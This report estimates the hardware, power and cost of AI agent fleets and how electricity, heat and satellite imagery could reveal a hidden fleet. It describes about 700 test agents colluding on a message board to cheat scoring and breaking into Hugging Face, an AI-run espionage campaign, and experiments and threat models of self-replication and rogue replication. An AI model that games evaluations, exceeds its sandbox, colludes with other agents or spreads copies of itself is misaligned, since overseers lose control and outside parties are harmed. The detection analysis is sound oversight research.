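Ten kilowatts adds almost nothing to the site's power for K3 on GB300s, but it adds between a quarter and a half for V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second. As GPUs become more efficient, ordinary computers will use a growing share of a fleet's electricity. They are also much easier to buy than GPUs.

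### Buying or renting the GPUs

imec collected advertised prices in July 2026 and spread the purchase cost over five years. Its results imply a price of about $40,000 for an H200 and $360,000 for a server with eight B200s, or $45,000 per GPU. The same calculation gives rents of about $3.50 an hour for an H200 and $5.30 for a B200. The next table uses the B200 prices for GB300s too. GB300s are newer and have more memory, so the real cost is probably higher.

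| Fleet of 1,000 agents | GPUs | Purchase | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, 30 tokens/s | 17 | $0.8 million | $90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, 58 tokens/s | 47 | $2.1 million | $250 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200, 30 tokens/s | 714 | $29 million | $2,500 |
| Kimi K3, GB300, 63 tokens/s | 333 | $15 million | $1,800 |
| Kimi K3, GB300, 56 tokens/s | 1,000 | $45 million | $5,300 |

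The first figure is higher if the GPUs come in whole servers, since three eight-GPU servers for V4 Pro would cost about $1.1 million to buy or $127 an hour to rent. At these prices, the cheapest way to start a fleet is with a single H200 running a small Qwen model. A server that can run GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro costs several hundred thousand dollars. The eight servers for tools would add $240,000 if they cost $30,000 each.

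Renting a B200 around the clock costs as much as buying a new one after about a year, and renting an H200 does after 16 months. An operator who needs a fleet for a month would save a great deal by renting.

The H200 fleet costs 27 times as much to rent as the GB300 fleet. In the AgentX benchmark, NVIDIA found that a token cost up to 10 times as much on H200 as on GB300. The gap is probably larger here partly because Artificial Analysis had to build its H200 set-up without NVIDIA's help.

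Large cloud companies pay much less than these rents. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* puts the cost to an owner of that size at $1.86 an hour for each GB200 GPU and $2.31 for each GB300. SemiAnalysis also gives throughput for K3 on five kinds of hardware, measured in August at 50 tokens a second per user. At 3,900 tokens a second per session, 1,000 agents would need:

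| GPU | Tokens/s per GPU, cached input included | GPUs for 1,000 K3 agents | Owner's cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 8,047 | 490 | $1,100 |
| B300 | 6,083 | 640 | $1,400 |
| GB200 | 4,579 | 850 | $1,500 |
| B200 | 3,976 | 980 | $1,700 |
| MI355X (AMD) | 1,622 | 2,400 | $3,700 |

vLLM's slightly later set-up needed only 333 GB300s for the same number of agents, so software work of a few weeks was worth about 150 GPUs. The difference between owner's cost and retail price also varies by chip. For the MI355X, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* lists $1.50 an hour for the largest cloud companies and $2.10 at retail.

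Costs on Vera Rubin are harder to estimate. Ibarra and colleagues found that it did five times as much work per dollar as GB200 when running DeepSeek-R1. If the gain were the same for K3, 1,000 agents would cost an owner about $300 an hour.

### imec's test of self-hosted coding agents

Hardware prices are a poor guide to the cost of finished work. imec gave the same 64 programming problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks, to Claude Code agents running on different models. It made about 100 runs, varied the number of agents working at once, and compared the cost of owning or renting the hardware with the cost of buying tokens from the model's developer.

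Adding agents slowed each one and eventually reduced total output. Qwen3.6 on one H200 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on four H200s served 32 agents comfortably. With 48 agents, tasks took twice as long as with Anthropic's commercial service. Total output collapsed above 48 agents with Qwen3.6 and above 64 with V4 Flash. imec attributes this to vLLM's default settings and too little room for caches.

GLM-5.2 did far worse on much better hardware. The eight B200s generated only about 175 tokens a second in total and were nearly saturated with 16 agents. Even with eight agents, tasks took three times as long as with the commercial service. imec suspects that the draft model reduced output at higher loads. It hadn't tuned any of its set-ups and expects that tuning can sometimes double a machine's capacity.

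Suppose 1,000 agents each take 20 minutes for a problem like these, which comes to 3,000 problems an hour. Scaling up imec's results gives the following costs for one hour's work:

| Model | Problems solved | GPUs needed | Tokens from the developer | Rented GPUs | Own GPUs, always busy | Own GPUs, busy 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.1% | 22 H200s | $2,700 | $76 | $20 | $67 |
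| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.9% | 100 H200s | $100 | $340 | $89 | $300 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63.3% | 632 B200s | $4,300 | $3,300 | $650 | $2,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5% | not available | $4,600 | not available | not available | not available |

The cheapest way to pay depends on the model. DeepSeek charges very little for cached input, which made up as much as 98% of what these agents read, so its service costs less than a third as much as renting H200s. For Qwen3.6, Alibaba's list price has no discount for cached input, and buying tokens cost 35 times as much as renting a GPU.

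The savings from owning hardware depend mostly on how busy the machines are. Four H200s running V4 Flash would have to be busy 89% of the time for five years to beat DeepSeek's prices. imec left out electricity, which at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would use up what little advantage remained. The B200 server running GLM-5.2 only has to be busy 15% of the time to beat the model developer's token price. Companies whose programmers use company-owned GPUs typically keep them busy 15 to 22% of the time, according to figures imec cites, because demand drops at night and over lunch. A fleet that takes its work from a queue can keep running through those hours and could get close to the "always busy" column, so owning hardware makes more financial sense for a fleet than for an office of developers.

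Rented GPUs cost about 7 cents per solved problem with Qwen3.6, 27 cents with V4 Flash and $1.76 with GLM-5.2. For work that Qwen3.6 can do, GLM-5.2 therefore costs about 25 times as much. Qwen3.6 may be good enough for a fleet that sends messages or fills in forms. In difficult work such as finding flaws in software, the problems it can't solve are often the valuable ones, and more attempts won't necessarily solve them.

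Renting hardware to run V4 Flash, so that the agents' traffic doesn't go to the model's developer, costs 3.4 times as much as buying tokens.

### One thousand agents in one place or in 1,000 homes

Sharing servers saves the most with small models. imec ran the same copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an H200 and on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, one of the small desktops in the second section. The Spark could serve only one agent reliably, and tasks took almost three times as long on it as with the commercial service. The Spark comes with a 240-watt power adapter. The other figures for home machines below also come from the second section.

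| Model | Separate home machine for each agent | Share of a server for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DGX Spark: up to 240 W, about $3,650 or more | H200 with 32 agents: 32–50 W, $1,260 |
| GLM-5.2 | Mac Studio with 512 GB: up to 480 W, $22,300 | Eight B200s with 16 agents: 625–1,000 W, $22,500 |
| Kimi K3 | Four Mac Studios: 1,000–1,920 W, $89,000 | GB300 with three agents per GPU: 420–670 W, $15,000 |
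| Kimi K3 | Four Mac Studios: 1,000–1,920 W, $89,000 | Vera Rubin with 32 agents per GPU: 99–123 W |

For 1,000 Qwen agents, 32 H200s would cost about $1.3 million and draw 32 to 50 kilowatts. A thousand Sparks would cost at least $3.7 million, could draw 240 kilowatts, and would work more slowly.

Running K3 on 1,000 home set-ups would take 4,000 Mac Studios, which would cost $89 million and draw 1 to 1.9 megawatts, compared with $15 million and 0.4 to 0.7 megawatts for GB300s. The GB300 servers also generate text four times as fast and use the original weights, while the copy that ran on four Macs was heavily compressed. A new rack of Vera Rubin GPUs would need about a tenth of the home machines' electricity.

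With GLM-5.2, unlike the other models, the server in imec's test cost about as much per agent as a Mac Studio and used more power. It averaged 175 tokens a second over the run, or about 11 for each of the 16 agents. A Mac Studio should write about 26 tokens a second, though it would be much slower at reading long inputs.

### Assumptions that change the answer most

The choice of model and chip matters most, as the fleet table shows, but speed is the easiest assumption to change because an operator can decide to wait longer. By Forkast's figure, running 1,000 V4 Pro agents at 20 tokens a second instead of 30 would cut their GPU-only power from 16 kilowatts to 11. For K3 on the MI355X, accepting 30 tokens a second instead of 50 raises output per GPU by 63%. With no speed requirement, output roughly doubles on Blackwell servers, peaking at 12,566 tokens a second per GPU in SemiAnalysis' *Running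 Kimi K3 on B300* and 9,079 in its *Running Kimi K3 on B200*. Raising K3's speed from 54 to 150 tokens a second multiplies the cost per token by 2.3 on GB300 and by 3.4 on GB200.

Time spent waiting for tools also reduces the number of GPUs needed, especially in the MLPerf rows, which count requests in progress. If agents spent 41% of their time on model calls, as in the coding traces, 1,000 agents would have about 410 requests open at once. K3 would then need 13 Vera Rubin GPUs instead of 31, or 410 GB300s instead of 1,000, provided there was room for the waiting agents' caches. Agents with slower tools would need even fewer GPUs.

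Two fleets of the same size can do very different amounts of work, because some models write far more tokens per task. On AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office-style tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 wrote 120,000 tokens per task over 83 turns, while the older Kimi K2.6 wrote 42,000 over 54. At 50 tokens a second, that writing would take K3 40 minutes per task and K2.6 14 minutes. A thousand K3 agents could therefore finish at most 1,500 such tasks an hour. 350 K2.6 agents could finish the same number, but with lower-quality results.

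## How many agents a campaign or autonomous operation uses

The previous section used round numbers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Documented cases give a better idea of what an operator might need. That need varies greatly, because some campaigns require only a few short texts from each account while others keep hundreds of agents busy for days.

### The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve. Some found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring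 worked.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied the records of about 1,300 agents. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents using the board were taking part in the attack, so 700 is probably close to the number running at once. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026) gives 1,200 as the number of attackers, but that is the number of agents that used the board.

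On 4 July, before the attack, the agents put so much load on an internal software service at OpenAI that it went down, and the company opened a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were exchanging messages again. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI dates the peak of the attack to 11–13 July. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the fleet ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

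Establishing the number of agents took much longer. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported in late August that the earlier assumption had been one or two. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) had put the number of recovered actions at about 17,600, a total that either one busy agent or hundreds could produce. A month later, the investigation in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* recovered more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had left on public websites, where they had been online for over two months.

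### The same fleet on an open model

These agents ran on OpenAI's own hardware, where 700 more would add little to the electricity bill. About 95% of them used a research model that the company didn't plan to release. An outsider who wanted a fleet of this size would need an open model and the hardware to run it. The next table scales the previous section's figures for 1,000 agents down to 700.

| Model, GPU and speed per agent | GPUs | Facility power | Rent per hour |
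|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, 30 tokens/s | 12 | 15–25 kW | $65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300, 58 tokens/s | 33 | 41–66 kW | $175 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, H200, 30 tokens/s | 500 | 0.5–0.8 MW | $1,750 |
| Kimi K3, Vera Rubin, 50 tokens/s | 22 | 69–86 kW | no price |
| Kimi K3, GB300, 63 tokens/s | 233 | 0.3–0.5 MW | $1,240 |
| Kimi K3, GB300, 56 tokens/s | 700 | 0.9–1.4 MW | $3,700 |

The rows for V4 Pro at 58 tokens a second and K3 at 63 are probably the best match, because they come from tests with long contexts, and METR describes most of the agents' records as very long, often many millions of tokens. An agent that writes 58 tokens a second for 41% of the time, as in the coding traces from the first section, produces about 6 million tokens in three days. That fits METR's description, so these speeds are about right. At these speeds, six days of rented GPUs would cost around $25,000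 with V4 Pro and $180,000 with K3.

An operator might need fewer than 700 agents for the same result. A single agent made two of the discoveries that made it possible to break into Hugging Face, and another made a third. Hundreds joined only after the first breach. METR couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. But these agents were a small part of a much larger fleet. If an operator had to launch 20,000 agents to end up with 700 useful ones, running V4 Pro at 58 tokens a second would take 940 GPUs and 1.2 to 1.9 megawatts.

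Open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, so 700 agents on an open model in July would probably have achieved less.

The investigators needed their own fleet of GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the records. They spent about $400,000 on model use and by the end could process up to 400 million tokens a minute. An agent in the AgentX benchmark processes about 3,900 tokens a second, so at that rate the investigators could have run about 1,700 agents at once, more than twice as many as took part in the attack.

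### An espionage campaign against 30 targets

The operators of an earlier campaign used AI agents on purpose, and probably used far fewer. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

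Anthropic doesn't give the number of agents, but it does report a peak of "multiple operations per second". In the coding traces, an agent made 8.8 model calls in 4.3 minutes, or one every 29 seconds. If the espionage agents worked at the same pace, and each call led to one operation, then:

concurrent agents = operations per second × 29

Two to five operations a second would imply about 60 to 150 agents, or two to five for each target if the group attacked all 30 at once. The true number could be lower, because a network scan may finish much faster than a software test and one model call can start several operations.

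Based on the previous section's figures, a fleet of about 100 agents would fit on one B300 server with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or on eight with K3. Each server would rent for around $42 an hour and draw about 10 to 16 kilowatts, assuming that a B300 needs as much power as a GB300.

The group needed no GPUs of its own because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls. That control also let Anthropic's systems detect the sustained activity, and the company spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. A group running its own copy of an open model wouldn't face that kind of monitoring, though its targets could still notice the intrusions.

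Open models have probably caught up with the one the group used. Epoch AI estimates that, as of October 2026, open models lag closed ones by six to seven months in hacking skills. That would put them level with closed models from spring 2026, which are newer than any available in September 2025. The campaign's agents often overstated their findings and sometimes made up data, so people had to check their results. An open model may have the same weaknesses.

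### 10,000 personas on one server

An influence campaign can look much bigger than either of these cases and need far less hardware. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 online personas, and each posts 20 messages of 500 tokens a day:

10,000 × 20 × 500 = 100 million tokens a day

100 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1,160 tokens per second

The model also has to process input for each message, such as a description of the persona and the conversation it is joining. At 2,000 tokens of input per message, that adds about 4,600 tokens of prefill a second. With Qwen3.6-27B, processing the input and generating the messages together take about 310 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of NVIDIA's rated speed for one H200. A single H200 running at half its rated speed could just about keep up, and would rent for $84 a day. An eight-GPU server would have ample spare capacity. Even if all the messages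 had to appear within the same eight hours, which triples the load, two or three H200s would be enough.

Test results support this estimate. In the July round of MLPerf Endpoints, CoreWeave's system generated about 6,500 tokens a second per GPU while answering single questions with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. But the estimate depends on short inputs. imec's coding agents, which had long contexts, generated far less text on eight B200s.

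A laptop that runs Qwen3.6-27B at 28 tokens a second could write the messages for about 240 personas, not counting the time it needs to read the input.

The estimate covers only writing the text. If an agent also had to log in, read the site and post each message through a browser, and each message took 4.3 minutes, the average for a coding request, 200,000 messages a day would require about 600 agents running at once. A small Qwen model would then need about 19 H200s, at 32 agents each. If each message took only 38 seconds, the median in the coding traces, 88 agents on three H200s would be enough. An operator can also have an ordinary program log in and post, and use the model only to write the messages.

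Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of campaigns. He took historical cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, split each into the texts, images and recordings it required, and measured the computing needed to generate them on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Ten V100s would provide more computing than even his upper estimate for any of the campaigns. They cost a few thousand dollars second-hand and together draw about 3 kilowatts at NVIDIA's rated power.

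One of Puri's cases is an automated campaign around the Brexit referendum, with about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. The 10,000 personas above would publish that many in 6 to 12 hours. All of his estimates assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small can run these campaigns successfully. However, he cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote more persuasive political messages than people did.

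### 10,000 agents on one problem

Hard research problems can use far more computing. In 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by running around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of work for one agent. *The Great Escape*, a study of agent swarms for Cisco's security research group, Talos, mentions this result (Fetterman, 2026).

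A fleet of this size running V4 Pro at 58 tokens a second would need 470 GB300s, which would cost about $220,000 to rent for 88 hours. With K3 at 63 tokens a second, the rent would be $1.6 million, and the fleet would draw 4 to 7 megawatts. These estimates don't imply that either model could have solved the problem.

The mathematics fleet has as many agents as the persona fleet but needs hundreds of times as many GPUs, because each mathematics agent works around the clock with a long context, while each persona is active for only a few seconds per message. Searching a large body of software for flaws would be more like the mathematics case, since thousands of agents could each examine a different part for hours.

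### Agents that copy themselves

A fleet could grow without anyone in charge of it. METR described this possibility in 2024 as rogue replication, in which AI agents get hold of money and computers, run more copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. An earlier METR threat model also covered autonomous replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares that earlier model with similar ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The main abilities in these threat models are acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement.

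Income would limit the size of such a population. According to FBI figures that Puri cites, business email scams cost victims $2.9 billion in 2023. If a population took in 1% of that, or $29 million a year, and spent it all renting GB300s, it could keep about 13,000 V4 Pro agents running at 58 tokens a second, or 1,800 K3 agents at 63.

Critics of the idea argue that adding agents also makes a population easier to detect and shut down, because more agents need more hardware and leave more traces. They accept that crimes that bring in money are hard to prevent, but think it would be relatively easy to stop the agents from spending that money on computing.

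Those who take the threat more seriously reply that there are large numbers of untracked GPUs around the world and that some companies rent them out with hardly any identity checks. A population of agents could also split into dozens or hundreds of independent groups, so that finding one wouldn't expose the others. They concede that the world could still limit the population's size, and that the agents would be unlikely to compete with legitimate companies, which have far more GPUs.

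The hardware figures support the second view for efficient models. If slow responses are acceptable, 26 eight-GPU B300 servers could hold 10,000 V4 Pro agents. With one server per site, each site would draw only 10 to 16 kilowatts. Running the same number of agents on K3 at 50 tokens a second would take more than 800 servers, and that many purchases or rentals would be much harder to hide.

The Hugging Face incident offers evidence for both sides, although those agents weren't running copies of themselves on their own hardware. They were so active that they caused the outage that first prompted an investigation. But OpenAI's tests were running again three days later, and much of the evidence went unnoticed on public websites until September.

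Experiments since 2024 have shown that open models can do much of the work of copying themselves to other machines. Pan and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the other machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents first had to break into a test server, then copy over the model and the software that runs it, and get the copy to answer requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had to install a Qwen model because it has no access to its own weights, succeeded in 81%.

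In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It made three working copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single instruction. Each copy ran on one data-centre GPU, either an H100 or an older A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

If every copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of attempts succeed, one copy would become 1,000 in about a day. At the 6% success rate that Air and colleagues measured with the larger Qwen model on its third step, it would take five days. Companies typically need ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures the paper cites, so copying speed is unlikely to be the main constraint.

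A shortage of suitable machines would probably limit how many copies the agents could make. The test servers each had an easy security flaw, no defences and enough GPU memory for the model, and the agents knew where to find them. Few servers on the internet have such GPUs, and Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable, though criminals already hijack servers that run AI models. Large file transfers and unusual GPU use could also reveal a new copy, but both are routine at companies that work with AI.

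These experiments measured the agents' ability to spread when researchers instructed them to. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations.

### Fewer agents for longer

An operator who wants to stay unnoticed could run a smaller fleet and wait longer. If work divided perfectly among agents, a tenth as many would take ten times as long at the same total cost. In practice, agents duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, so smaller fleets waste less. Fetterman quotes an example from Noam Brown of OpenAI in which four agents finish a task in half the time one would need, at twice the total cost.

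In that example, quadrupling the number of agents doubles the speed. The next table applies both assumptions to a task that takes 10,000 agents 88 hours, with V4 Pro as the model.

| Concurrent agents | Time if work divides perfectly | Time at Brown's ratio | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours | 0.6–0.9 MW |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 12 days | 59–94 kW |
| 100 | 1 year | 37 days | 10–16 kW (one B300 server) |

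One server might therefore take between five weeks and a year to do what a large fleet does in less than four days. Brown's example was a rough illustration, and the ratio may not hold over such a wide range. For independent tasks, such as checking thousands of separate programs, the column for perfectly divided work is more realistic.

Running fewer agents for longer works poorly when the opportunity may disappear. In the Hugging Face attack, most of the 700 agents were active from around noon on 11 July until early the next morning, for a total of about 9,500 agent-hours. Fifty agents would have needed eight days to do the same amount of work, but Hugging Face cut off access on the 13th. However, a fleet of 50 might have gone unnoticed for longer.

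Some work also needs several agents at once, though not necessarily hundreds. METR concluded that the agents on the message board reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent risked failing its own exercise, or sent information back automatically after its run had ended, so other agents had to be there to use the results.

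Espionage allows more time. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations, so half as many agents working twice as long could have served much the same purpose. The operator with 10,000 personas can't reduce its hardware by working more slowly, because the messages have to appear every day, but one server is enough.

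## Physical signs and the fleet size at which they appear

A fleet of 700 agents can draw from 15 kilowatts to 1.4 megawatts, depending on its model and chips. Whether anyone notices depends on what is normal for the site. A steady 4 kilowatts in a house has led to inspections, while 100 kilowatts is an ordinary load for business premises. The electricity company sees the load, neighbours may notice noise and warm air, satellite images show cooling equipment, and chip sellers know who bought the GPUs.

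### Electricity in a home

The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a steady 1.2 kilowatts, but its supply can usually deliver far more. Many American homes have a 200-amp connection at 240 volts, and electricians normally plan for continuous loads of up to 80% of that, or 38 kilowatts. A British home with a 100-amp fuse can draw 23 kilowatts. Two or three B300 servers would stay within the American limit, though the house would then use as much electricity as 25 average ones. The servers could hold about 770 to 1,150 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents if slow responses were acceptable.

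Electricity companies have helped to find such households before, in searches for indoor cannabis farms, which need powerful lamps. British Columbia changed its law in 2006 so that municipalities could get the addresses of homes that used more than 93 kilowatt-hours a day, about three times the provincial average. The next table applies this threshold to machines from earlier sections, running at full load all day.

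| Equipment | Agents | Electricity per day | With an average household's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Mac Studios (2025) | 1 on Kimi K3 | 24 kWh | 55 kWh |
| One H200 | 32 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24–38 kWh | 55–69 kWh |
| Fourteen RTX 3090s | 42 on Qwen3.6-27B | 118 kWh | 149 kWh |
| One B300 server | up to 384 on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 240–384 kWh | 270–415 kWh |

The list would have included the hobbyist's rig of 14 graphics cards but not the single H200, which by the previous section's estimate can just about generate all the messages for 10,000 online personas.

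A cut-off this low also flags many innocent people. Electric heating alone can exceed it in a cold winter, and electric cars have added to household consumption since 2006. Sacramento's public utility gave police more than 33,000 tips about high-use households over about a decade. Residents who sued said police had come to homes where nobody was growing anything.

Heat and noise may reveal a server sooner than its electricity bill does. Nearly all the power a computer draws ends up as heat, so a B300 server in a house gives off as much heat as seven to eleven electric heaters. Removing that heat would take about the full capacity of a typical American home's central air conditioning. Data-centre servers also have fans loud enough to hear through a wall.

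### What the law allows police to measure

In 1992, federal agents in Oregon pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's home from a parked car and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used the image, some tips and his electricity bills to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 cannabis plants. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that scanning a home this way is itself a search and normally requires a warrant. Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *R. v. Tessling* (2004), where police had used a heat camera from an aircraft.

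The *Kyllo* ruling rests on the privacy of the home. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, so a warehouse full of servers probably has less protection than a house.

Courts have also limited the use of meter data. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city-owned utility conducts a search when it records a home's consumption every 15 minutes, because the pattern shows what people are doing inside. The court found this search reasonable because the city used the data to run its grid, but warned that it might rule differently if police had easier access to the data. In November 2025, a California court ended Sacramento's practice of giving police bulk data when no investigation was under way. In 2010, British Columbia's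 Court of Appeal ruled that inspectors couldn't enter homes without a warrant on the basis of high consumption alone.

In the United States and Canada, a utility may well know that a house uses 25 times the normal amount of electricity, but police generally need another reason for suspicion before they can enter it.

### Electricity at business premises

Electrical loads that would stand out on a residential street are common on an industrial estate. A small business in Europe often has a 100-amp three-phase supply, which can deliver 69 kilowatts. A large supermarket may draw a couple of hundred kilowatts day and night, much of it for refrigeration.

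Data centres use electricity in a recognisable pattern, with a high load that hardly changes between day and night. A fleet that takes its tasks from a queue would have the same pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, examines which other electricity users share it. At 100 kilowatts, a data centre resembles millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States. At 1 megawatt, it resembles large hospitals, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges. At 10 megawatts, the utility can see the load, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a total capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

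Illegal mines are much smaller and offer a closer comparison with a hidden fleet. In May 2021, West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, England, expecting a cannabis farm. Officers had noticed frequent visitors, ventilation ducts and a lot of wiring, and a police drone had detected considerable heat. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity. The heat had shown that the unit was using a lot of power, but not whether lamps or computers were using it. Mining machines typically draw one to three kilowatts each, so the site probably used 100 to 300 kilowatts. That much power could run roughly 150 to 700 Kimi K3 agents on GB300s at 63 tokens a second.

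Malaysia has had the problem on a much larger scale. Its main electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises where miners had used electricity illegally between 2020 and August 2025, and put its losses at about $1.1 billion, or about $80,000 per site. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, $80,000 would pay for a load of about 90 kilowatts for a year.

These numbers show that a utility can find many sites of this size when their operators steal power. It can compare the electricity flowing into a neighbourhood with the total its customers' meters record, then search wherever some is missing. A fleet operator who pays for its electricity leaves no such gap. The Malaysian figure also doesn't show how many mines the company missed.

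### Reporting rules and grid connections

A European Commission regulation requires data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their existence. Member states may lower this threshold but can't raise it, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry's association, EUDCA. Germany set its threshold at 300 kilowatts in 2023.

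IT power excludes cooling. At 1,250 watts per GPU, 500 kilowatts would supply 400 GB300s, which could run between 400 K3 agents and 23,000 V4 Pro agents. Someone hiding a fleet wouldn't file a report, so the rule would mainly help investigators see which large loads already have an explanation.

Special rules for grid connections start at a much higher level. A 2025 Texas law applies to new customers of 75 megawatts or more. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy asked the federal energy regulator to write rules for loads above 20 megawatts that connect to the transmission network. The only 10,000-agent fleet in this comparison that comes close to 20 megawatts is the least efficient one, K3 on GB300s, which draws 12.5 to 20 megawatts. A local utility will still check its lines and transformers when a customer asks for a bigger supply, and it may ask what the power is for.

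An operator can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, but this leaves other signs. A diesel generator yields roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours per litre, so a 1-megawatt site would burn nearly 7,000 litres a day and need a tanker delivery every few days. Gas turbines need permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how researchers at Epoch AI use such permits, land-use maps and aerial images of cooling equipment to find large data centres.

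### Cooling equipment seen from above

Satellites can search for data centres without anyone's cooperation. The most useful sign is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment changes with the size of the site, which they measure in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one NVIDIA H100, and they allow about 1 kilowatt of power for each.

| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling | How common it is elsewhere |
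|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Rare beside a building this small |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt data centre needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. A row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd, because only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, and those are often small rooftop units. A 1-megawatt data centre uses the same kind of equipment as hospitals and supermarkets. Of the roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, around 180,000 have central chillers and 2.5 million have packaged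 units. A 100-kilowatt data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is weak. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single small study can't establish the smallest size anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

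Even a much better program that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand US commercial buildings would give investigators 5,900 false alarms to check.

DataCentreNews UK reports that the British company SatVu can record thermal images day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. A shipping container in such an image would be between three and four pixels long and less than one wide. The image could show that known equipment is running, but it would be a poor way to search a city for one warm container.

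Searchers also rely on leads that may not exist for a secret fleet. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and then scanned images of the county for buildings that looked like Amazon's other data centres. Most fleets in this comparison wouldn't need their own building. A thousand GB300s fill 14 racks, which would fit in one large room.

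### The largest site someone could hide

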